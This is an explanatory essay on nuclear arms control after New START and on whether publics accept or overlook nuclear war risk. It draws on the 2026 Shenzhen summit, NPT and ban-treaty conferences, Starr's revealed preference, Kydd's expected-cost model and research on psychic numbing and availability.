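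Arms controllers reject the first assumption. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argues in *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) that the existing force is "more than sufficient" to deter any adversary. It has more than 1,550 warheads on nearly 700 missiles and bombers, and much of it would survive an attack. The number of Chinese silos makes little difference if deterrence only requires that enough weapons survive to do unacceptable damage, but it matters a great deal if deterrence requires the ability to destroy an enemy's missiles before they are launched. Defenders of the second view say a president needs some option other than killing civilians in cities.

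The other objection is that Russia and China would respond. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told CFR she did not understand how anyone could expect the United States to add warheads without the other two doing the same, which would leave it with "the same problem that you started with". Long's supporters could reply that American restraint has not prevented a build-up, since China has been expanding while American numbers stayed level. That is true, but an American expansion could still speed up a build-up.

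By some estimates that CFR cites, the United States could deploy about 1,900 more warheads within a decade, nearly everything it has in storage. Congress has already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed. CFR adds that Russia has even more warheads in reserve, which is correct for the total but misleading for long-range weapons. About 1,794 of Russia's 2,604 stored warheads are tactical, which leaves around 810 for strategic missiles and bombers. Gottemoeller warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead if both sides raced to load warheads. The sizes of the reserves suggest that any such lead would depend on Russia loading faster and would not last unless it built more warheads.

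Both sides in this argument accept deterrence, so a voter who thinks nuclear weapons keep the peace could agree with either Long or Kimball.

### The Shenzhen summit

Officials kept meeting after the treaty expired, mostly in private. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) held talks in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, as they have occasionally since 2010. None of them has described the results, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

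American and Chinese officials have also discussed an American allegation that China secretly set off a nuclear explosion of about 10 tons in June 2020. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests recorded two tiny seismic events on the day of the alleged explosion, but said its data could not establish what caused them. Its network can identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests would allow inspectors to visit the site, but it is not in force. Trump has meanwhile threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

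Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. It was the first summit of the three countries with the largest arsenals, and it lasted less than two hours. In a short joint declaration they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They also promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

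*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the leaders did not set a date, place or agenda for this dialogue. They did not promise to limit or reduce any weapons, and their declaration does not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The declaration is also weaker than the one the same three countries made with France and the United Kingdom in January 2022, which included the "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after signing the 2022 statement, so stronger wording would not necessarily have made much difference.

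Trump made his best-known remark that morning, in a Fox News interview before the meeting. He said China was building nuclear weapons "hot and heavy", and that when he asked the Chinese to stop, they asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his own. "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," he said, but he called such cuts "a hard thing" for him to do. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) gives the exchange in full. Taken literally, his figure of ten goes much further than Kimball's claim that the present force is enough. But Trump was explaining why he found cuts difficult and did not propose any. A cut of 2,000 would still leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads in its stockpile, nearly three times as many as China.

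Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China has long done, but this time he did not repeat that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate. The omission was one small sign of movement, but it may mean little because his statement was short.

Russia soon lowered expectations. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Ryabkov said the summit might become "a certain starting point", but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, as Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026) reported. He ruled out early formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China included. In early December there were still no negotiations in any format.

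Kimball wants the five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would suit China less than countries with large arsenals, because China would have to stop at about a sixth of the American stockpile. But a freeze would be easier to start than a three-way treaty, because satellites can watch for new silos and submarines, though not for extra warheads.

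### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban treaty

Most countries have no nuclear weapons and take part in disarmament diplomacy mainly through two global treaties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise in Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

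Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review it about every five years. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which international inspectors had been monitoring. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward and called a third failure "disastrous".

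The NPT stays in force whether or not its members agree on a document. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue: a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation in 2022, and Iran in 2026. The failures are therefore not direct evidence that members have stopped supporting the treaty. But countries that gave up the right to nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament have seen no new arms reduction treaty in sixteen years, and three conferences have failed to agree on what to do about it.

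Frustration with that promise helped produce the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a UN conference adopted in 2017 and which took effect in 2021. It forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. At the end of November 2026 it had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a reprint of a UN report. Together they are just over half of the world's states, but none has nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not bind countries that stay out of it.

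At the ban treaty's first review conference, which closed on 4 December, member states attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" in a joint declaration (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

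Supporters hope that the treaty will make nuclear weapons less respectable, even in countries that reject it. So far, this effect is hard to find in the nuclear powers' policies. The number of usable warheads has risen every year since the treaty's adoption, though the treaty did not cause the rise. In its statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), the Arms Control Association credited the treaty with strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons but said it had not put "adequate pressure" on the states that have them. The association urged members to press for a freeze and for new American-Russian talks, which are much more modest aims than abolition.

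Opposition to the ban is strongest in Europe, where 33 of 47 states opposed it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Most of these states rely on American nuclear weapons for protection through NATO. However, a government's vote at the United Nations may not match what its citizens want.

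## The view that the public has accepted the risk

Citizens of nuclear-armed democracies could have voted out the governments that keep the weapons. Americans have held twenty presidential elections since 1945 and have never elected a candidate who proposed to give up the country's nuclear weapons while its rivals kept theirs. British and French voters have never elected a government that proposed this either. People who think the public has accepted the risk see these results as repeated decisions to keep the weapons. They argue that everyone has known roughly what the weapons do since Hiroshima, and that if enough voters had objected, some party would have won power by promising to get rid of them.

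Elections are weak evidence when every serious candidate supports the weapons, since voters then have no way to choose disarmament. An election in which a major party offers to disarm is a better test, and Britain held one in June 1983.

### The British election of 1983

In 1983 Labour campaigned on a non-nuclear defence policy. It promised to cancel Trident, the American submarine missile that Britain planned to buy, and to refuse the cruise missiles that NATO wanted to base in England. Defence rarely matters much in British elections. In 1979 only 2 per cent of people told Gallup that it had affected their vote, but in 1983 one poll ranked it second only to unemployment. Jones (1987) reports in *British defence policy* that the Conservatives led Labour by 54 points on whether Britain should keep its nuclear arms, and that 42 per cent of those who thought of deserting Labour gave defence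 as the main reason. Jones concludes that the electorate preferred the "tried, and trusted policies of the past".

British voters were paying more attention than usual when they turned the alternative down, which is a problem for the view that the public would reject the weapons if it paid attention. In *The Public and Atlantic Defense*, which compares opinion in seven NATO countries, Flynn and Rattinger agree that the missile question contributed heavily to Labour's defeat, though they found that it made little difference to the German election of the same year. Labour lost again in 1987 and dropped unilateral disarmament two years later.

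But an election settles many questions at once. Britain had won the Falklands War the year before, and Labour had recently split. Fenner Brockway, a veteran Labour peace campaigner, told the party's conference that more people had voted to end Trident and cruise than had voted for Margaret Thatcher. Polls partly support his claim. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* shows that opposition to American missiles in Britain was 54 per cent in January 1983, 42 per cent in May and about 50 per cent in the autumn, although the wording of the question varied. Jones also cites a 1986 poll in which only 13 per cent supported buying Trident.

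These answers are consistent if many people wanted Britain to keep its own nuclear weapons but did not want American missiles or an expensive new system. Even among Labour voters, 61 per cent told Gallup in 1980 that giving up nuclear weapons was a bad idea. In 1983 the British seem to have accepted having nuclear weapons, but not every weapon their government proposed.

Acceptance could also explain why the subject so rarely matters in other elections. Flynn and Rattinger observe that people demand less of a public good, and rate it less important, when its supply seems assured. Voters who think deterrence is working have little reason to raise the subject. In the seven countries, strong majorities favoured armed resistance to an attack, and most people accepted the need for a balance of power between East and West. They were much less convinced that adding weapons to either side would make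 anyone safer.

### Starr's method

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed a general method for using people's behaviour to infer which risks they accept. It relies on revealed preference, the idea that behaviour is a better guide than statements to what people value. Starr thought that society finds an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and dangers by trial, error and correction. If people have driven cars for decades and the road death rate has settled, that rate should show roughly how much danger they will accept in order to drive.

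Starr estimated the risk of each activity in deaths per hour of exposure, and its benefit in dollars per person per year, from what people spent on the activity or what it added to their incomes. He separated voluntary activities, which people can give up, from involuntary ones, where somebody else decides how much danger they face. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main findings. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted. People accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The death rate from disease seemed to serve as a standard for judging other risks.

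In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Starr even applied the method to the Vietnam War, which was then under way. Starr assumed that society expected some long-range benefit from the war, and concluded that its risk to society as a whole was close to the average risk from disease.

One could try the same for nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and that such a war would kill half the population. Each person then has a 0.5 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war each year. Disease, Starr's yardstick, kills a little under 1 per cent of Americans a year, so the nuclear risk would be more than half as large. That is very high for a risk that nobody chooses individually. Starr's third-power rule could still allow it if the benefit were large enough, since under the rule ten times the benefit justifies a thousand times the risk.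 Someone who believes that nuclear weapons have prevented a third world war might well put the benefit that high. But nobody has measured this benefit independently, so anyone who already assumes that the public accepts the risk can choose a benefit large enough to justify it.

Nuclear weapons also fit the method badly because the risk is involuntary. A skier who dislikes the danger can stop skiing, and the accident figures will reflect that decision. Hardly anyone can reduce their exposure to nuclear war without moving to a remote part of the southern hemisphere, so their continued exposure is poor evidence of what they would choose. Starr's method also depends on trial and error and needs accident records, but there has been no nuclear war since 1945 from which society could learn that it had set the level of risk too high.

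Starr warned that people may accept an involuntary risk because of "the influence of authorities or dogma". The warning seems apt for nuclear weapons, because governments kept their war plans secret. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) cites the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, who reported that the expected deaths from carrying out the American war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. Ellsberg wrote of a risk that "the presidents and Joint Chiefs were consciously accepting". Voters knew that a nuclear war would be terrible, but they could hardly have accepted that plan without seeing it.

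Starr's numbers are shaky even for ordinary risks. Part of his evidence was that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour, about what a miner would have earned without any danger, and found that risk rose in proportion to the remaining pay. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit to Starr's data was a power of 1.8. His curve for involuntary risks was based on four points. He had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Without that point, the exponent was about six. The refitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also crossed, so the data did not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

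Otway and Cohen still thought that people accept a risk more readily when they have some control over it. If that is true, it counts against the view that the public has accepted the risk of nuclear war, because people have very little control over that risk.

### Asking people directly

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic and their colleagues replied to Starr in 1978 with a survey. Seventy-six members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and said how much risk would be acceptable in each. If society had already reached acceptable balances, as Starr believed, the participants should have judged the riskier activities to be more beneficial, but there was little sign of this. They mostly thought that present risks were too high. However, the levels of risk they called acceptable were higher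 for activities they considered more beneficial. So they were willing to accept more risk for more benefit, but they did not think that society had balanced the two well.

The members of one civic organisation do not represent a country, and nuclear weapons were not among the 30 items (the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman later asked Americans about 100 risks). Telling a researcher that a risk should be lower also requires no sacrifice, and a person can want a risk reduced and still judge it worth bearing. Most drivers, for example, would like safer roads but keep driving. But the study does undermine the inference that if people live with a risk, they find it acceptable. To draw that inference about nuclear weapons, one has to show that people think they are getting something in return for the risk.

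### The bargain that deterrence offers

What they are supposed to get is a lower chance of war between major powers. Kydd (2019), in *The Sturdy Child vs. the Sword of Damocles*, offers a way to judge whether this is a good bargain. Nuclear optimists emphasise that the weapons make war rarer, and pessimists that they make it more destructive. Kydd argues that both matter and that one should multiply them to get the expected cost of war. On this measure, nuclear weapons make the world safer if

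p₁ × D₁ < p₀ × D₀

where p₁ is the yearly chance of a major war with nuclear weapons and D₁ is the damage it would do, and p₀ and D₀ are the same quantities for a world without them. In other words, the weapons must divide the chance of war by more than they multiply its damage. If they make a war ten times as deadly, they have to make it less than a tenth as likely.

The table works through an example with invented numbers. Only the 2 per cent has some historical basis, since great-power wars have averaged about two a century in the modern era, according to *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022). For simplicity, every major war in the example becomes a nuclear war if the world has nuclear weapons.

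| Invented case | Chance of major war per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons | 2% | 50 million | 1 million |
| Nuclear weapons, war very unlikely | 0.1% | 500 million | 500,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, break-even | 0.2% | 500 million | 1 million |
| Nuclear weapons, war fairly unlikely | 1% | 500 million | 5 million |
| Nuclear weapons, war very unlikely but followed by famine | 0.1% | 2 billion | 2 million |

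The result depends mostly on the yearly chance of nuclear war. If it is 0.1 per cent, the weapons halve the expected deaths, and if it is 1 per cent, they increase them fivefold. The damage matters too, as the last row shows, but 500 million deaths could rise only about sixteenfold before exceeding the world's population, and estimates of the chance of war differ by far more than that. Rendall thinks the true figure is closer to one in a hundred than to one in a million, but that is true of both 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, so it doesn't settle whether the weapons raise or lower the expected deaths.

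The chance of war without nuclear weapons, p₀, is also in dispute. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, Mueller quotes the defence analyst Edward Luttwak, who credits the terror of nuclear weapons with preventing another world war since 1945. Mueller doubts that they made much difference. If major war had become just as unlikely for other reasons, p₀ would also be 0.1 per cent. Expected deaths without nuclear weapons would then be 50,000 a year, and the weapons would have raised them tenfold.

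Kydd does not say which side is right, but finds, in the optimists' favour, that costlier wars have a lower expected cost in strategic models because the players adjust their behaviour. In a simple game of chicken, for example, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each can escalate or concede. If only one escalates, it takes the prize. If both concede, they split it, and if both escalate, they fight a war that costs each of them D. In equilibrium, each state escalates with probability 1/(1 + 2D), which leaves the other indifferent between its two choices. When D rises from 10 to 100, the chance of war falls by a factor of about 90, so the expected cost of war falls by a factor of about 9.

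Kydd's other point for the optimists is that in the wars of the past two centuries, the deadliest were so rare that expected casualties fell as the size of war increased. The only nuclear attacks in those wars were the bombings of 1945.

In the game of chicken, war happens only when both sides choose to escalate. In *Article Review 138*, a review of Kydd's paper, Phillips (2020) objects that nuclear crises may be more like accidents, because each step creates another chance for events to get out of control, whatever the leaders intend. If so, there may be a minimum below which the chance of war can't fall. Kydd counts this possibility in favor of the pessimists' view, along with the higher maximum damage and people's aversion to very large losses. Someone with this aversion would consider one war that kills 500 million people worse than ten that kill 50 million each.

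A floor on the chance of war would greatly strengthen the case for arms reduction. Once the two sides have enough warheads to push the chance down to that floor, more warheads increase the damage a war would do without making war less likely. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, by contrast, raises the possibility that smaller arsenals would make war less destructive but more likely.

The calculation also depends on whose deaths count. Rendall calls deterrence a "front-loaded" good because people alive today get most of the benefit, while much of the expected harm falls on later generations. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of one is about 5 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a thousand. Rendall considers eventual disaster almost certain if nothing changes, but concedes that the weapons may be worth the risk for the countries that have them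 if the yearly risk is as low as many people think. If it is that low, voters who mostly care about themselves and their children could knowingly accept it.

### What British respondents thought of the bargain

Some people do seem to have reasoned in this way. In the summer of 1987 Peter Jones, a political scientist, and Gordon Reece, a lecturer in engineering mathematics, surveyed British attitudes to nuclear defence. *The Political Parties, Nuclear Weapons and the Future* explains that earlier polls had given only snapshots of opinion and that the two wanted to find out why people believed what they did. Many respondents thought nuclear war probable in the long run but still considered deterrence, in words Rendall quotes, "apparently the best option currently on offer for maintaining the peace". Most also expected to die if a nuclear war came.

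This is the closest thing to direct evidence for acceptance. These respondents did not think the risk was small or remote from their own lives, and they still preferred deterrence to the alternatives. Rendall cites a similar American finding that people who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons.

But respondents could have thought deterrence was the best option on offer and still believed a safer one was possible, in which case they had not accepted the risk. The same survey found that Britons did not believe their country could do anything to remove the risk, which is consistent with this reading.

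### What the view predicts

If people have weighed the risk of nuclear war and accepted it, reminding them of it should not change their preferences much. Someone who has already taken into account that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people should give about the same answer after reading a description of one. They might reasonably change their answer if the description included facts they didn't know.

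Some British polls raise doubts about how settled these preferences are. Peace News' *Bruce's Tribe*, a collection of polls from a pacifist newspaper, lists two Gallup surveys in which support for giving up nuclear defence, whatever other countries did, rose from 33 per cent in August 1986 to 44 per cent in September. That rise is too large to put down to sampling error alone. Ritchie and Ingram (2013), in *Trident in UK Politics and Public Opinion*, report that support for giving up nuclear weapons after Trident generally grew when pollsters mentioned a cost of £20–25 billion. This is weaker evidence against acceptance, because the price may have been new to many respondents but gave them no information about the danger.

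The view also implies that the people who know most about nuclear weapons will be at ease with present policy. They have had the best opportunity to weigh its benefits against the risk, so if the benefits justify the risk, they should be the least likely to want a change. If specialists turned out to be more dissatisfied than everyone else, it would be harder to believe that the public is quiet because it understands the risk.

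## The view that the public fails to attend to the risk

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, thinks the public tolerates nuclear weapons largely because it gives the danger less attention than it deserves. Rendall calls nuclear war a "predictable surprise", a term for a disaster that catches decision-makers unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to foresee it. COVID-19 was another example, because experts had warned of a pandemic for years and governments still did little to prepare.

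Rendall argues that deterrence has some chance of failing each year and that, if this remains true, it will almost certainly fail eventually. The first failure might be small, with a state firing a few weapons at enemy troops, but Rendall thinks states cannot keep every nuclear conflict limited for the rest of history, just as they cannot avoid such conflicts altogether. The present arrangement will therefore end in catastrophe unless something changes. A world government could in principle enforce disarmament, but states put their sovereignty first. Rendall thinks people who want to be safe tolerate this situation partly because they misjudge rare disasters and partly because those alive today can expect to escape most of the harm.

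### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one war in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
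| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

The formula assumes that the yearly chance of nuclear war never changes, which is almost certainly false. The chance was presumably much higher in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1997. Such fluctuations make little difference if the long-run average stays the same, but a lasting decline greatly lowers the total risk. If the chance starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every twenty years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about one in four.

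A risk can stay above zero forever without making disaster inevitable, if it shrinks fast enough. Rendall allows that something like this could happen if new technology made nuclear weapons irrelevant or if the stable peace within Western Europe spread. The claim that disaster is inevitable depends on things continuing roughly as they are. The yearly chance of nuclear war could also rise, for example if more countries build nuclear weapons.

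### Availability

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. In a 1973 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people listened to lists of 39 names. A list might contain 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. When asked whether their list had more men or women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names.

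Rendall compares asteroids with plane crashes. By one 1994 estimate, the average American was about equally likely to die from either, because asteroid strikes are far rarer but one could kill much of the world's population. Plane crashes seem the greater threat because people hear about them more often. Nuclear war is more like an asteroid strike. Few people now alive remember Hiroshima, and in 2019 about a quarter of young Russians could not name a time when anyone had used the bomb.

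Experience can make people discount a rare event. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) describes a choice between two decks of cards. Every card in the safe deck paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. Of the players who learned about the decks by drawing as many practice cards as they liked, only 24 per cent chose the safe deck, compared with 72 per cent of those who saw charts of the exact odds. Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give most weight to recent events, and a rare event has usually not happened recently.

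But people learn about the risk of nuclear war from descriptions, not by drawing cards. Weber points out that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they read about them, though they sometimes ignore them altogether. People also don't seem to think nuclear war is unlikely. In two 2018 surveys that Rendall cites, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to half. Availability may explain why nuclear war rarely comes to mind unprompted, but it doesn't fit well with the estimates people give when asked.

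### Psychic numbing

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling as the scale of a harm grows. A candle makes an obvious difference in a dark room and hardly any in daylight, and each added death may similarly have less effect on people when many have already died. Researchers often describe this with a power function, in which the perceived size of a loss is proportional to the number of deaths raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean no numbing. A study of how people perceive war deaths estimated the exponent at 0.32, so a war with eight times as many deaths seems only about twice as large.

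Numbing on this scale would distort people's judgement of deterrence even if they thought about it carefully. By Kydd's measure, weapons that make a war ten times as deadly are worth having only if they make it less than a tenth as likely. But with an exponent of 0.32, ten times as many deaths feel like only about twice as many, so a person who relied on that feeling would think the weapons worth having if they cut the chance of war by about half.

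In the same study, however, the exponent rose to 0.99 when the researchers gave the deaths per day instead of per war, so the numbing almost disappeared.

The best-known experiments on numbing are about saving lives. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 54 students to imagine they were officials of a small country and to compare aid programmes in pairs. Two of the programmes would each supply clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of these two with the same alternatives, never with each other, and rated the small-camp programme higher. When the researchers later asked them directly, 44 per cent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 42 per cent had no preference.

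In their second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They sent it to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

In the third study, 165 students said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher number for diseases that killed more people. Among these students, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the students ranked three treatments and could see how many lives each would save, most put the one that would save the most lives first.

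These results have only partly replicated. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment replicated both times. The experiment with paired programmes failed to replicate three times, and participants instead leaned towards saving a smaller share of a larger group. Numbing therefore seems to depend on how people make the comparison, and it may not govern how they think about nuclear war.

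*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* provides some evidence of numbing in a nuclear setting. In its experiments, 2,957 Americans read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could shorten by dropping a nuclear bomb on a city. Fewer supported the strike when it would cut expected American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than when it would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although it saved 8,000 soldiers in both cases. Numbing predicts this result, but respondents may also have valued bringing the deaths to an end. The experiments measured willingness to use nuclear weapons rather than attention to the danger of nuclear war.

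Few studies have directly tested the psychological explanations for public inattention to nuclear risk. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles on the subject published between 1987 and January 2024. They mention two that used psychic numbing as an explanation and one that used availability. Only 57 of the 256 articles reported samples representative of the general population. Most of the evidence for the psychological explanations comes from research on other subjects, such as refugees, farming and storms.

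### False comfort from near misses

People may take a long run of good luck as proof that a system is safe. Rendall gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. After many successful flights, NASA officials had grown relaxed about small design flaws.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this by asking people, including NASA staff, to rate the manager of a space mission. They rated a manager whose mission had escaped failure by luck about the same as one whose mission had simply succeeded. In further experiments, participants who learned of earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not.

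A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (abstract quoted in Schneier 2015, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*) found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People could conclude from this that the safeguards worked or that the world was lucky Petrov was on duty.

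The first interpretation seems more common. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, describes safety professionals as almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings. If the same is true of nuclear weapons, specialists should be more worried than the public, whereas the acceptance view implies the opposite.

Many people have never heard of Petrov, though, so the incident can't reassure them. Their comfort is more likely to come from the decades without a nuclear war, and some of that comfort is reasonable. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 47 per cent chance of getting through 75 years without a nuclear war, compared with 93 per cent if the risk were 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore about twice as likely at the lower risk, which is mild evidence for that figure. This evidence is far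 too weak to support the claim by some defenders of deterrence that the record shows it is reliable.

### A limited capacity for worry

Another proposal is that people have a limited capacity for worry. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about several risks from 0 to 10, before and after reading a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed.

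The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a much larger test. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked what people in the United States, Italy and China worried about, and what they and the news media paid attention to. As the pandemic took hold, attention to climate change fell, but worry about it did not. This suggests that the limit is on attention, not worry.

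That version fits the public's attitude to nuclear war fairly well, because people can sincerely fear it and still spend their time on inflation or illness. This need not be a mistake, since someone with limited attention might sensibly save it for problems that are more urgent or easier to influence.

Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a danger take one step against it and then stop, apparently because the step relieves the worry. Farmers who feared climate change, for example, tended to change their irrigation, adjust their pricing or lobby the government, but seldom did more than one of these. An arms treaty might have a similar effect on voters, though nobody seems to have tested this. Rendall makes the related point that governments can use half-measures to appear to deal with the problem while leaving most of it in place.

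### Anders, Lifton and Schell

Philosophers and other writers held a version of this view long before the experiments. The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956) that people can now make things whose effects they can't imagine, a mismatch he called the "Promethean gap". A person can picture and grieve for one death, perhaps ten, but the death of millions produces hardly any feeling. Anders thought some stimuli are too large to notice, just as others are too faint. He called the result "blindness to the apocalypse" and thought people had a duty to stretch their imaginations until they could feel an appropriate fear.

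The American psychiatrist Robert Lifton introduced the term "psychic numbing" after interviewing survivors of Hiroshima, many of whom told him that they had very quickly stopped feeling anything. Lifton saw this as a defence that let them function among the dead. He later argued that people who live under the threat of nuclear war numb themselves in a milder way. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues distinguish this defence against overwhelming feeling from the numbing in their experiments, which is a limit of perception. The difference matters for alerting the public, because a better description of the scale may reach people who have failed to grasp it but may make those who are avoiding a painful thought avoid it harder.

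Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, was most concerned with human extinction. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he argued that extinction is especially hard to think about because nobody would be left to experience it, and because it would also prevent future generations from being born. He wrote that most people avoid thinking about it and return to their private concerns.

Almost any behaviour can be made to fit the philosophical version, since calm people can be described as blind to the danger and frightened people as beginning to see it. Anders's claim also seems too strong if he meant that people can't grasp the danger at all, since he and Schell wrote books to help them do so. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey was more pessimistic and did not expect any human being "to learn the meaning of nuclear war". If Humphrey is right, the public is failing to attend to the risk, but telling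 people more about it will not help.

### Leaving the cost to later generations

Rendall's other explanation, which doesn't depend on psychological bias, is that deterrence is "front-loaded". Its benefits, which include status as well as safety, come before most of its harm. The yearly risk of nuclear war determines how much of that harm today's voters escape. At 0.1 per cent, people who are now middle-aged would probably never see a nuclear war, but at 1 per cent, the people now alive bear much more of the risk themselves.

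Nuclear deterrence puts later generations at risk because the damage from a war could last. If a war harmed only the people alive when it happened, each generation would enjoy its own years of deterrence and run its own risk, which would not be unfair to later ones. But a large nuclear war might impoverish the natural world permanently, and if humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live will be born after it. Rendall compares this potentially endless damage with a Soviet conquest of the United States, which might have lasted a few decades. Using nuclear weapons to deter such a conquest was like Athens and Sparta risking the ruin of much of the planet to deter each other.

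This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the public is inattentive, because voters who care mainly about people now living could understand the arithmetic and still accept the risk for selfish reasons. Rendall does not think that every generation consciously gambles in this way, but concedes that generations may have a real conflict of interest, which better information would not remove.

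The two explanations predict different reactions to the table of accumulated risk. Inattentive voters should be disturbed to learn that a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to a 39 per cent chance of war within 500 years. Selfish voters would see little reason in the columns for 10 and 50 years to change their minds. Rendall hopes that describing nuclear war as nearly certain in the long run will make the public take more notice, but also warns that three decades of climate negotiations have shown how little privileged countries will give up for future generations.

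### What reminders should do

If the public is quiet because it is not paying attention to the risk, reminders and information should make people more concerned and change what they want their governments to do. Even a reminder with no new facts should have some effect, whereas it should have almost none if people have accepted the risk.

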